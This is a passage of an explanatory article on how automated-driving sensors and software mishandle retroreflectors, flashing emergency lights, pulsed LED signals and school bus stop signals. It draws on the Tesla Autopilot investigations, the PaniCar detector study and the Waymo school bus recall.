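Gump and colleagues have not yet tested the method in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds noise. Each lidar also needs its own calibration, and dust, condensation or a scratched lens could make that calibration inaccurate. They recorded 50 short exposures of each scene because longer ones would have overflowed the sensor's photon counter, and taking that many would be harder from a moving car. They add in their supplement that pileup may sometimes be too severe to correct without a filter. The experiments are good evidence that the model describes the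 glare correctly, but they do not yet show that a car could rely on it.

### Why older lidars hid the problem

Researchers have published little about blooming despite its apparent severity. Gump and colleagues say this is because older lidars avoided it by design. Their main example is the Velodyne HDL-64E, a spinning lidar with 64 lasers. It has two groups of 32 detectors, each with its own optics, and only one detector in each group is active at a time. Stray light from a stop sign can still spread inside the housing, but the neighbouring detectors are not recording when it arrives.

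Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual* confirms that each block of 32 lasers fires one pulse at a time, in step with the other block. In its timing table, successive pulses are about 0.73 microseconds apart. Light can travel to an object 109 m away and back in that time, so almost every echo within the sensor's 120 m range returns before the next laser fires.

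Gump and colleagues write that Velodyne chose this design to prevent blooming from retroreflectors, citing a 2012 edition of the manual. The 2011 edition describes the design without giving that reason, but it lists an adaptive power system for minimising saturation, so the company knew that strong returns could be a problem.

The design's drawbacks were its weight of up to 13 kg, its spinning housing, and a much sparser picture than a camera produces. Solid-state arrays are smaller and cheaper because they drop the spinning parts and put many pixels behind one lens, but sharing a lens brings the glare back. The kit in the 2026 experiments is a partial compromise that switches on six rows of pixels at a time, so the glare appears as horizontal bands across the image. The team still got better results by modelling bands of 17 rows, which suggests that the glare spread further than the kit's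 documentation implied.

According to Gump and colleagues, the widely used driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset contain very little glare because their creators recorded them with older lidars that suppress it. A detector could therefore do well on all three without having to handle a stop sign whose glare spreads across the scene. Jungerman and colleagues point out that most general-purpose robotics simulators treat a lidar as a perfect rangefinder, so simulation doesn't fill the gap either.

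Nobody has published a count of how often blooming affects lidars on real roads. Automotive lidar makers keep most of their signal processing secret, and some may already correct for blooming. Without correction, it would affect a lidar on almost every trip, because signs, license plates and cones are so common.

### Missing distances from vests in an orchard

Spinning lidars have trouble with reflectors too. Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, describes a large orchard robot from New Zealand that used a Velodyne VLP-16, a smaller spinning lidar with 16 beams. Everyone working near the robot had to wear a high-visibility vest. The lidar recorded the vests' reflective strips as very bright, but the distance readings for those points were often missing.

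A program that used only distances would have had gaps in its data where the vest was brightest. The gaps interfered with one of Bell's programs, which grouped neighbouring points into objects. Bell worked around them by using distances measured at points just outside the strips, such as those on the wearer's body. The thesis doesn't establish why the readings were missing. An overloaded receiver is a plausible cause, but blooming doesn't explain the gaps well, because it adds false distances at neighbouring pixels rather than removing readings from the reflector itself.

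### Finding signs and vests by their brightness

Bell also used the strong returns to make a robot slow or stop for vests. The VLP-16 reports intensity on a scale from 0 to 255 and reserves values above 100 for retroreflectors. Bell's program kept only the points above 100, found their distance, and slowed or stopped the robot if any were too close. To test the emergency stop, people in vests walked up to the parked robot and also threw vests at it while it was moving. The stop triggered in all 50 attempts. In more than 20,000 frames recorded while driving around an orchard, nothing else exceeded the threshold, although some leaves close to the sensor almost did.

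The main limitation is the gap between neighbouring laser beams. Bell estimated the greatest distance at which a beam is certain to hit a vertical strip as

r = w / (2 tan(α/2)),

where w is the width of the strip and α is the angle between beams. A 5 cm strip and beams 0.8 degrees apart give a distance of 3.6 m. In a test with 863 views of people wearing vests, the program detected all of them within 4 m and became less reliable beyond that. The robot could stop within 1.4 m, so this was enough. For a car to be certain of hitting the same strip from 50 m, its beams would have to be less than 0.06 degrees apart.

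The campus shuttle in Texas that found road signs by their brightness used the same model of lidar, the VLP-16. Neel and colleagues set the intensity threshold within the range that the VLP-16 uses for ordinary surfaces, so without its other checks, the shuttle might have mistaken some of the leaves in Bell's orchard for signs. At its top speed of 3 m/s in those tests, the shuttle could stop within its reliable detection range of 10 m by braking gently, at 0.45 m/s². To stop in the same distance, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to brake without delay at 9.6 m/s², which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road.

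A lidar program can use brightness to find reflective material, but it can't tell from brightness alone what the material is attached to. *Active Optics for Hyperspectral Imaging of Reflective Agricultural Leaf Sensors* (2025) describes a system that uses lidar to find plant sensors marked with retroreflective tape. Glass and other shiny surfaces produced false returns of similar intensity, so the researchers had to group the points into clusters to pick out the tape. Bell's program did not have this problem because the orchard contained almost no other reflectors. On a city street, the same program would also respond to licence plates and road signs.

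### How factories allow for reflectors

Factories have dealt with reflectors for much longer. A safety laser scanner monitors an area around a machine or driverless vehicle (the protective field) and stops the machine when someone enters it. If a reflector distorts the distance reading, the scanner may locate a person outside the field when they are inside it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) sets requirements for these scanners in IEC 61496-3, a standard for devices that detect people by diffusely reflected light. Its references include ISO 20471, the high-visibility clothing standard. CENELEC's *CLC/TS 61496-3:2003* (2003), a European version of the scanner standard, already referred to an earlier clothing standard. IEC 61496-3 also includes diagrams on the minimum reflectivity of materials and on how light reflected by the background affects detection, so it covers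 both surfaces that return too little light and interference from bright ones.

Acktar sells black, white and retroreflective test targets based on the European version of the standard. Its *Safety Scanner calibration* describes these three surfaces as the optical limit cases. Testing with dark clothing alone would not be enough, because a scanner that detects a black target might still misjudge the distance to a retroreflective one.

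Installers then add a margin for the remaining error. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance organisation, warns that reflectivity can contribute to wrong readings and tells users to observe the manufacturer's supplementary safety distances. For a scanner on a driverless vehicle, the calculation can take the form

field width = vehicle width + 2 × (measurement tolerance + reflector supplement + ground-clearance supplement).

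The ground-clearance supplement protects feet, which extend beyond the part of the leg that the scanner detects. For some scanners, the reflector supplement is 350 mm and applies when a retroreflector is within 6 m of the protective field. Added on both sides, this supplement alone would widen the field of a 1 m wide vehicle by 70 cm.

This margin keeps the vehicle farther from people to compensate for the scanner's error, but does not reduce the error itself. Factory staff can find the reflectors along a fixed route, cover or move some of them, and accept a slower vehicle near the rest. A car on a public road passes reflectors that its designers could not map in advance, and an extra 35 cm on each side would often reach into the next lane or onto the pavement.

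## Flashing emergency lights and pulsed LED signals

Flashing beacons and traffic signals produce their own light, unlike reflective clothing and signs, which only return light from a car's headlamps or lidar. Emergency crews use flashing lights because sudden changes in brightness attract the attention of drivers who are not looking for a hazard. Cameras can have trouble with both beacons and signals. At night, a bright flash can spoil the camera's image of the vehicle carrying the light. Many LED lamps look steady to people but switch on and off rapidly, so in daylight a camera's short exposure can happen while the lamp is off and record the signal as dark.

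### Crashes into parked emergency vehicles

In January 2018, a Tesla Model S hit the back of a fire engine parked along a motorway in Culver City, California. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, a summary by the law firm Babst Calland, federal crash investigators found that the driver had relied too heavily on the system. Similar crashes followed, and in August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation.

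NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses sixteen crashes between January 2018 and January 2022 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles or road-maintenance trucks. All of them happened on motorways or similar roads. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 245 m in that time.

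NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. All eleven cars detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all. The drivers had mostly satisfied Tesla's attention check, even though having their hands on the wheel didn't prove they were watching the road.

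The cars reacted late. In most of the sixteen crashes, the car sounded a collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half it also braked automatically. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. Most of the cars therefore eventually detected an obstacle, but these figures don't show what caused the delay.

NHTSA later widened its review to 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) counts 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, with 14 deaths. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least 5 seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

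NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than its checks on them justified. The agency criticised the name. It also criticised the way Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. On the technology, NHTSA said only that crashes were often severe when a disengaged driver met a situation beyond Autopilot's ability to detect and respond, and it did not name flashing lights as a cause.

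The other frontal crashes suggest that this kind of failure can happen without flashing lights. NHTSA's detailed analysis found 143 frontal crashes up to August 2022. Only sixteen crashes were on its June 2022 list of emergency and maintenance scenes, so most of the 143 probably involved something else. In a fatal 2023 crash in Virginia, for example, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway.

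Flashing lights could still raise the risk. To find out, analysts would need to know how often cars on Autopilot pass parked vehicles safely, with and without flashing lights. The crash counts are also incomplete, because Tesla usually receives automatic data only when airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police report.

Tesla had already updated its software to try to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark. NHTSA asked the company about the updates in October 2021 but didn't report in its closing documents how well they worked.

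### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, covering every model with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, describes the remedy as better driver warnings and less confusion about which functions are active. The recall addressed driver attention but did not address the detection of parked vehicles.

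On the same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a letter in which the agency told Tesla that, in tests with the camera obscured, it could not find any difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began.

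NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update works.

A separate investigation deals more directly with the cameras, examining Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, in conditions that impair their view. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes with a similar pattern, the system either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation, which NHTSA upgraded in 2026, covers poor visibility in general rather than flashing lights in particular.

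### How flashes lower a detector's confidence

The official investigations did not determine whether flashing lights can interfere with a car's vision software. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested this on commercial cameras and openly available object detectors. They first circulated the work in 2024 as *EpileptiCar*.

Researchers fitted red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They ran four widely used detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it fell below 0.4. At a detection threshold of 0.5, those three would have discarded the car in those frames. In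 one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The team attributes the drop to lens flare, which is stray light inside the lens. Flare changes the mix of dark, bright and coloured tones in the part of the image that shows the car. The car then looks less like those in the detector's training images, so the score falls. When the flash ends, the flare disappears and the score recovers.

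Feldman and colleagues calculated which frequencies were present in the rise and fall of the scores. The scores from all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second, which was absent when the lights were off. A light sensor pointed at the same flashing lights in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency. This is strong evidence that the flashes make the scores rise and fall. The evidence that they do so by changing the tones is weaker, because it comes from comparing frames, not from an experiment that altered only the tones.

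The team repeated the test with a smartphone and with the cameras of six commercial systems besides the Tesla's, one from an unnamed carmaker and five that owners can add to a car. Scores again fell below 0.4 when the lights were on. However, the team used these products only as cameras and ran its own detectors on the footage, so the results don't show whether the products themselves would have missed the car.

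Some lights had much more effect than others. The team tried 14 flash patterns, seven on a set of blue lights and seven on a red and blue set. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue set, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Colour alone probably does not explain this difference, because a separate test with blue, yellow and red lights produced large swings with every colour. The two sets may also have differed in brightness or flash timing.

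Darkness made the effect worse. The team filmed a Ford Fiesta from 5 m away with a smartphone as daylight faded, making ten recordings at 15-minute intervals. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still have detected the car throughout that test. Whether flashing lights cause a detector to miss a car therefore depends on the lights, the camera, the detector and the threshold.

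The team added three different object trackers to Faster R-CNN, and none compensated for the lost detections. Many driving systems use trackers to link detections of the same object across frames, which might be expected to bridge short gaps. The slow flashing may be part of the reason they failed here. At 1.3 cycles per second, each cycle lasts about 0.8 seconds, or 23 frames at 30 frames per second, so a dip in detection can last much longer than a single frame.

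The team also varied the distance between 3 and 30 m. Average confidence was highest at 10 m. At shorter distances the lights saturated much of the image, and at longer distances they hid the small outline of the car. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 30 m in about a second, which is too little time to stop. Confidence fell between 10 and 30 m, which suggests that the effect may be stronger at the distances where a car on a motorway needs to react, but the team did not test those distances.

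### What the study can say about the crashes

*PaniCar* does not show what caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or to recordings of the crashes, and they say the crashes may have had other causes than the ones they found. Tesla trains its software on its own driving footage, which may include many more emergency vehicles than the general photographs used to train the open detectors.

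Flare also cannot explain why radar failed to prevent the crashes in cars that had it, since flashing lights do not affect radar echoes. Driver-assistance software often discounts echoes from stationary objects to avoid false alarms. Such a system could react late to a parked fire engine whether or not the engine's lights were on. The late warnings that NHTSA recorded fit both explanations equally well, and both may have contributed.

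The team sent its findings to NHTSA and to the manufacturers. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not "responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". It did not name the systems or give a cause, but its reply confirms that the problem extends beyond laboratory detectors. Tesla said it appreciated the report, but that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its reward programme for reporting security flaws. The paper discusses deliberate misuse of such lights, but its main case is an ordinary police car or ambulance with its lights on.

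### Removing the flare

Feldman and colleagues tried four existing programs that remove flare from photographs on frames from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The average confidence of the detector Faster R-CNN was 0.63 on the original frames and at most 0.59 on the processed ones. Making a photograph look better to people evidently did not make the car easier for the detector to find. Three of the four programs also took more than 40 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, while a camera running at 30 frames per second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame for all the processing.

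The team's fix, called Caracetamol, uses a small neural network to remove the flare from each frame. A retrained copy of the car's detector then runs on the cleaned frame, while the original detector runs on the untouched one. The software combines the two sets of detections, so the car keeps everything the original detector found.

Retraining required night images of flashing lights, which are scarce, so the team added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night images from a public collection of driving photographs. It then tested three detectors on the YouTube videos. The table shows each detector's average confidence for cars and the share of its scores above 0.5.

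| Detector | Average, original | Average, retrained only | Average, retrained with flare removed | Above 0.5, original | Above 0.5, retrained with flare removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

Retraining gave Faster R-CNN almost all of its improvement, while YOLOv3 needed both retraining and flare removal. SSD got worse with retraining alone and improved only modestly with both, so a carmaker could not assume that the method would work on its own detector.

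Whether detection improved also depends on the confidence threshold. YOLOv3's lowest score rose from 0.18 to 0.59, a large improvement for a system with a threshold of 0.5, because every score now exceeded it. But the share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would have detected fewer cars than before.

Removing the flare takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, and YOLOv3 with this step still ran at 38 frames per second on the slower of two graphics cards. That timing covers only one detector, but the complete design also runs the original detector on every frame. The evaluation measured confidence and speed but not false alarms, which matter because the combined system can keep mistakes from either detector. The team trained the flare-removal network partly on images from the same YouTube collection that it used for testing, so a trial on new footage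 would be more convincing. A digital alert from the emergency vehicle could avoid the problem by warning the car without using its camera.

### LED signals that a camera records as dark

People can see an emergency light flashing, but most cannot see the much faster pulses of many LED traffic signals, electronic speed signs and vehicle lamps. Engineers usually dim an LED by switching it fully on and off many times a second and changing the share of time it is on, a technique called pulse-width modulation. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) explains that this gives a wider range of brightness than reducing the current and avoids a shift in colour at low current.

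According to IEEE (2018), a white paper by an engineering group on car cameras, most people see a light as steady when it pulses more than 90 times per second, because the eye blends the pulses together. A camera in bright daylight needs a very short exposure to avoid an overexposed image, and if that exposure falls between two pulses, the lamp appears dark. The white paper illustrates this sensing failure with two consecutive frames of the same traffic light. The lamp is red in the first frame and appears off in the second, though a person there would have seen red throughout.

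The probability is easy to work out. Suppose the lamp repeats its cycle every T milliseconds and is on for t of them, and the camera's exposure lasts e milliseconds. The lamp is then off for T − t milliseconds in each cycle. The camera records no light from it only if the whole exposure fits inside that gap, so the exposure must start within the first T − t − e milliseconds of the gap. If the start is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle,

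chance of recording no light = max(0, (T − t − e) / T).

A lamp that pulses 100 times a second has a cycle length T of 10 ms. If it is on for 2 ms in each cycle and the exposure lasts 1 ms, the chance that a frame misses the pulse entirely is (10 − 2 − 1) / 10, or 70%. Every frame overlaps a pulse once the exposure reaches 8 ms, but some frames may still catch only the edge of a pulse and show the lamp as very dim. An exposure of a full cycle, 10 ms, always collects one whole pulse's worth of light.

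This chance is an average, and a camera can miss the pulses for many frames in a row. Wittpahl and colleagues give the example of a camera running at 30 frames per second. If a lamp pulses exactly 180 times a second, it completes six cycles between frames, so every frame captures the same point in the cycle. The lamp then looks constantly lit in the video, or constantly dark if that point falls in the gap between pulses.

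At 180.5 pulses per second, each frame catches a slightly later point in the pulse cycle, so the recorded lamp brightens and fades once every two seconds. If the lamp is on for 10% of the time and each exposure lasts 1 ms, it appears dark in the recording for about 1.4 seconds of every two, or roughly 43 consecutive frames. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 m in that time. Software that needs a second or third frame to confirm a signal might therefore wait too long.

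Flicker can also make an ordinary light look like a signal. IEEE warns that a headlamp that flickers on a video screen may look like a turn signal. It also mentions reports of drivers who used cameras in place of mirrors and mistook an ordinary car behind them for an emergency vehicle.

Many cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes each row of the image slightly later than the one above. Some rows may be exposed during an LED pulse and others between pulses, which produces dark bands across the picture. On an electronic speed sign, a band could hide part of a number. The white paper says that flicker may cause software to misidentify traffic signals and speed signs, but it does not report how often this happens or whether it has caused crashes.

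### Changing the lamp or the camera

Deegan points out in *LED flicker* that LED lamps and cameras developed largely apart. Lamp makers had little reason to consider cameras. According to Wittpahl and colleagues, the main restriction is that LEDs must pulse more than 90 times per second so that people do not see the flicker, and engineers can otherwise choose the rate and pulse length that suit their product.

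Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), the state's manual of traffic signs and signals, advises agencies that want to accommodate automated vehicles to consider the refresh rate of LED signals. It also lists refresh rates among the features of electronic message signs that driving automation may struggle with. Neither passage sets a minimum rate.

*Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue*, from ATSSA, an American trade association for road-safety equipment, reports that experts suggested rates above 200 pulses per second may be a good starting point. The formula shows how much that would help, and the table gives the chance that a frame records no light from a lamp that is on 20% of the time.

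| Pulses per second | 1 ms exposure | 4 ms exposure | 8 ms exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 200 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 800 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the rate from 100 to 200 pulses per second halves the exposure a camera needs to always catch the lamp, from 8 ms to 4 ms. But for a camera with a 1 ms exposure, it reduces the chance of missing the lamp only from 70% to 60%, and eliminating misses would take 800 pulses per second. Longer pulses would also help, since a lamp that is on 90% of the time at 100 pulses per second is never dark for the whole of a 1 ms exposure.

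Lamps that pulse faster would help every camera on the road, but agencies would have to replace or adjust equipment that already works well for people. Carmakers can change their own cameras much sooner. When cameras dealt mainly with lamps on mains electricity, engineers could match the exposure time to the supply. With a 60 Hz supply, an exposure of 8.33 ms, or any multiple of it, removes the flicker. LED lamps have no common rate to match, so the usual remedy is an exposure of at least 11 ms, which covers a full cycle of any lamp that pulses 90 times a second or more.

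Wittpahl and colleagues compared exposures of 5 and 11 ms in a simulation of 24 combinations of camera and lamp settings. The longer exposure made the lamp's brightness vary less and kept the lamp distinguishable from its background more of the time. The simulation used a simplified pixel instead of a real camera, but the result agrees with the arithmetic above.

A longer exposure has costs, however. An 11 ms exposure admits eleven times as much light as a 1 ms exposure, so a sunlit scene may be overexposed unless the sensor is less sensitive or can store more charge. It also blurs anything that moves across the image. The width of the blur is

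blur in pixels = angular speed × exposure × pixels per degree.

A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view has 25.6 pixels per degree. If the car turns at a junction at 30 degrees per second, a 1 ms exposure blurs the scene by less than one pixel and an 11 ms exposure by about eight. A person half a metre wide covers about 24 pixels at a distance of 30 m, so the longer exposure would blur the image by about a third of that person's width. On a straight road, distant objects hardly move across the image, so the blur is much smaller. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a longer exposure would cause the most blur at junctions, where recognising both signals and pedestrians matters most.

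A camera can combine a short and a long exposure of the same scene. Software must take the traffic light from the long exposure and the moving pedestrian from the short one. If it uses the wrong exposure for part of the image, or if something moves between the two exposures, the combined image contains errors. IEEE lists such motion artefacts among the difficulties with these cameras.

Longer exposures also worsen the flare from emergency lights. Feldman and colleagues varied a smartphone's exposure in the dark from 2 ms to 33 ms, and Faster R-CNN's scores became less stable as the exposure grew. The long exposure that works best for reading an LED traffic signal therefore works poorly for detecting a police car with flashing lights at night. A camera could use different settings by day and by night, but in the dark it needs a fairly long exposure to record unlit objects.

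### A standard for measuring flicker

Until recently, carmakers and camera suppliers had no agreed way to measure flicker. The IEEE group began work in 2016 on a standard for the image quality of car cameras, which IEEE (2025) published in March 2025 as IEEE 2020-2024. Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists seven performance indicators, including flicker and flare. Imatest makes camera-testing software and helped write the standard.

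Deegan (2022), in *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, describes three measures that the group developed. The first, the flicker modulation index, measures how much the recorded brightness varies:

flicker modulation index = 100 × (maximum − minimum) / (maximum + minimum).

A lamp whose recorded brightness swings between 30 and 90 has an index of 50, and a steady lamp has an index of 0. The index can also describe bands in an image or the effect of a pulsed headlamp on the scene it lights.

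The flicker detection index is the probability that the lamp is distinguishable from its background in a given frame. Wittpahl and colleagues counted it as distinguishable if it was at least 10% brighter than the background. The index corresponds closely to the formula for missed pulses. A lamp that is completely dark in 70% of frames can't score above 0.3.

The modulation mitigation probability is the chance that the recorded brightness is close to its expected level. It is stricter than the detection test, because a frame that catches only the edge of a pulse may pass that test and still be much too dim. It was also the hardest measure to define. In their simulation, Wittpahl and colleagues first took the expected level from a lamp that was on continuously, which a lamp with short pulses could never reach. With an 11 ms exposure and a lamp that was on for 10% of the time, the formula gave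 an expected level of 8.25 units of light, but the camera could collect at most 3.4. The results made no sense until the team found this mistake, which is a good reason to test a measure before it enters a standard.

A camera's score on these measures does not show whether the car will recognise a red light. The software might recognise a lamp that disappears from every third frame, or miss one that is only dim. In its 2018 white paper, IEEE set the group the goal of relating the flicker measures to computer vision performance. The photographic flare removers in *PaniCar* show why this matters, because they were designed to improve images but made the detector slightly worse at finding cars. IEEE has authorised work on a revision of the standard, which will also address how fitting a camera in a vehicle and the vehicle's movement affect image quality.

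## School bus lights and stop arms

The flashing lights on a fire engine warn drivers of a hazard, but drivers must stop for the red lights on a stopped school bus. When children get on or off an American school bus, its driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign hinged to the side of the bus. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a long bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking where the driver can't see them.

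All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus's lights and stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo* (2025), although the rules for oncoming traffic on divided roads vary. In Texas, drivers must stop completely and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This differs from an ordinary stop sign, where a driver stops briefly and goes when the way is clear. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with the requirement to stay stopped. Many of its cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on, which is a decision failure.

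### Cars that moved off too early

Waymo designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September.

Waymo described the result in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software would then calculate that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off to get out of the way. The features that caused this were older than the August release but had not done so until the predictions changed.

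The software had one rule to stay still for the signals and another not to block the bus, and it wrongly gave priority to the second. Its prediction that the bus was about to leave was also poor, because the signals were the best available evidence of what the bus would do next. A school bus with its stop arm out is not about to drive away, so a car waiting for it can't be holding it up.

In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo on a side street stopped facing the right side of a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, past the crossing control arm and close to children getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm. The Atlanta case reached the media, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped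 school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought earlier similar incidents were very likely.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. At the end of the month, the company decided to fix it before the next regular software release, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop cars from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said the fault had caused no collisions.

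This explanation comes from Waymo alone. It fits the Atlanta incident well but doesn't seem to cover every case. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, points out that in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or even slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. If a car never slowed, a video from the bus can't show whether its software failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and planned badly.

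The counts are also consistent with a second cause. Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November, while Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

### Violations after the update

Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found them on its own cameras when the news from Atlanta prompted officials to review the footage.

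On 20 November, the district told Waymo that five violations had happened since the company's 5 November letter reporting its software updates. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had paused its service, had a fix, and planned a recall. Waymo refused to pause its service.

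Those five violations are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. Waymo received its 20th Austin citation on 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update.

In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the company brought two cars for four hours of tests. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo mentions collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was also checking how well its cars recognised the signals, which would be unnecessary if the only fault were in planning. Two or three more violations followed the tests,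 and by mid-January the district had counted 24.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January incidents had a different cause from the cause given in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

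Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two lanes in each direction and no median. The morning was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo stayed stopped and contacted remote assistance, whose staff advise driverless cars from a distance but don't steer them. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, saw the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" on screen. Before the assistant answered, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by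 people, and nobody was hurt.

The November update dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus. Even if it worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this incident, because the car had received information that there was no bus with active signals to wait for.

The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The arms were out in clear daylight, so a good live view of the bus should have been enough to answer correctly. The picture may have been delayed, of poor quality, or missing the side of the bus with the arms. The assistant may also have had a good picture and answered carelessly. The remedy depends on the cause and could range from better video to better training.

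One wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. A wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be about to cross, while a wrong "Yes" makes the car wait longer than it needs to. It would therefore be reasonable to require stronger evidence for "No", such as agreement from a second assistant or a few more seconds in which the car detects no signals. This would delay the car whenever a bus really had finished loading, and remote assistants are there partly to keep cars from blocking traffic by waiting too long.

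NHTSA had already identified remote assistance as a possible weakness. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, the agency asked Waymo to describe the assistants' role at stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or an assistant could decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the screen that assistants use. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants.

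The NTSB is also examining the other Austin incidents. They include one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route and one on 25 March that the agency added later, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of them. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

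### The recall query of November 2026

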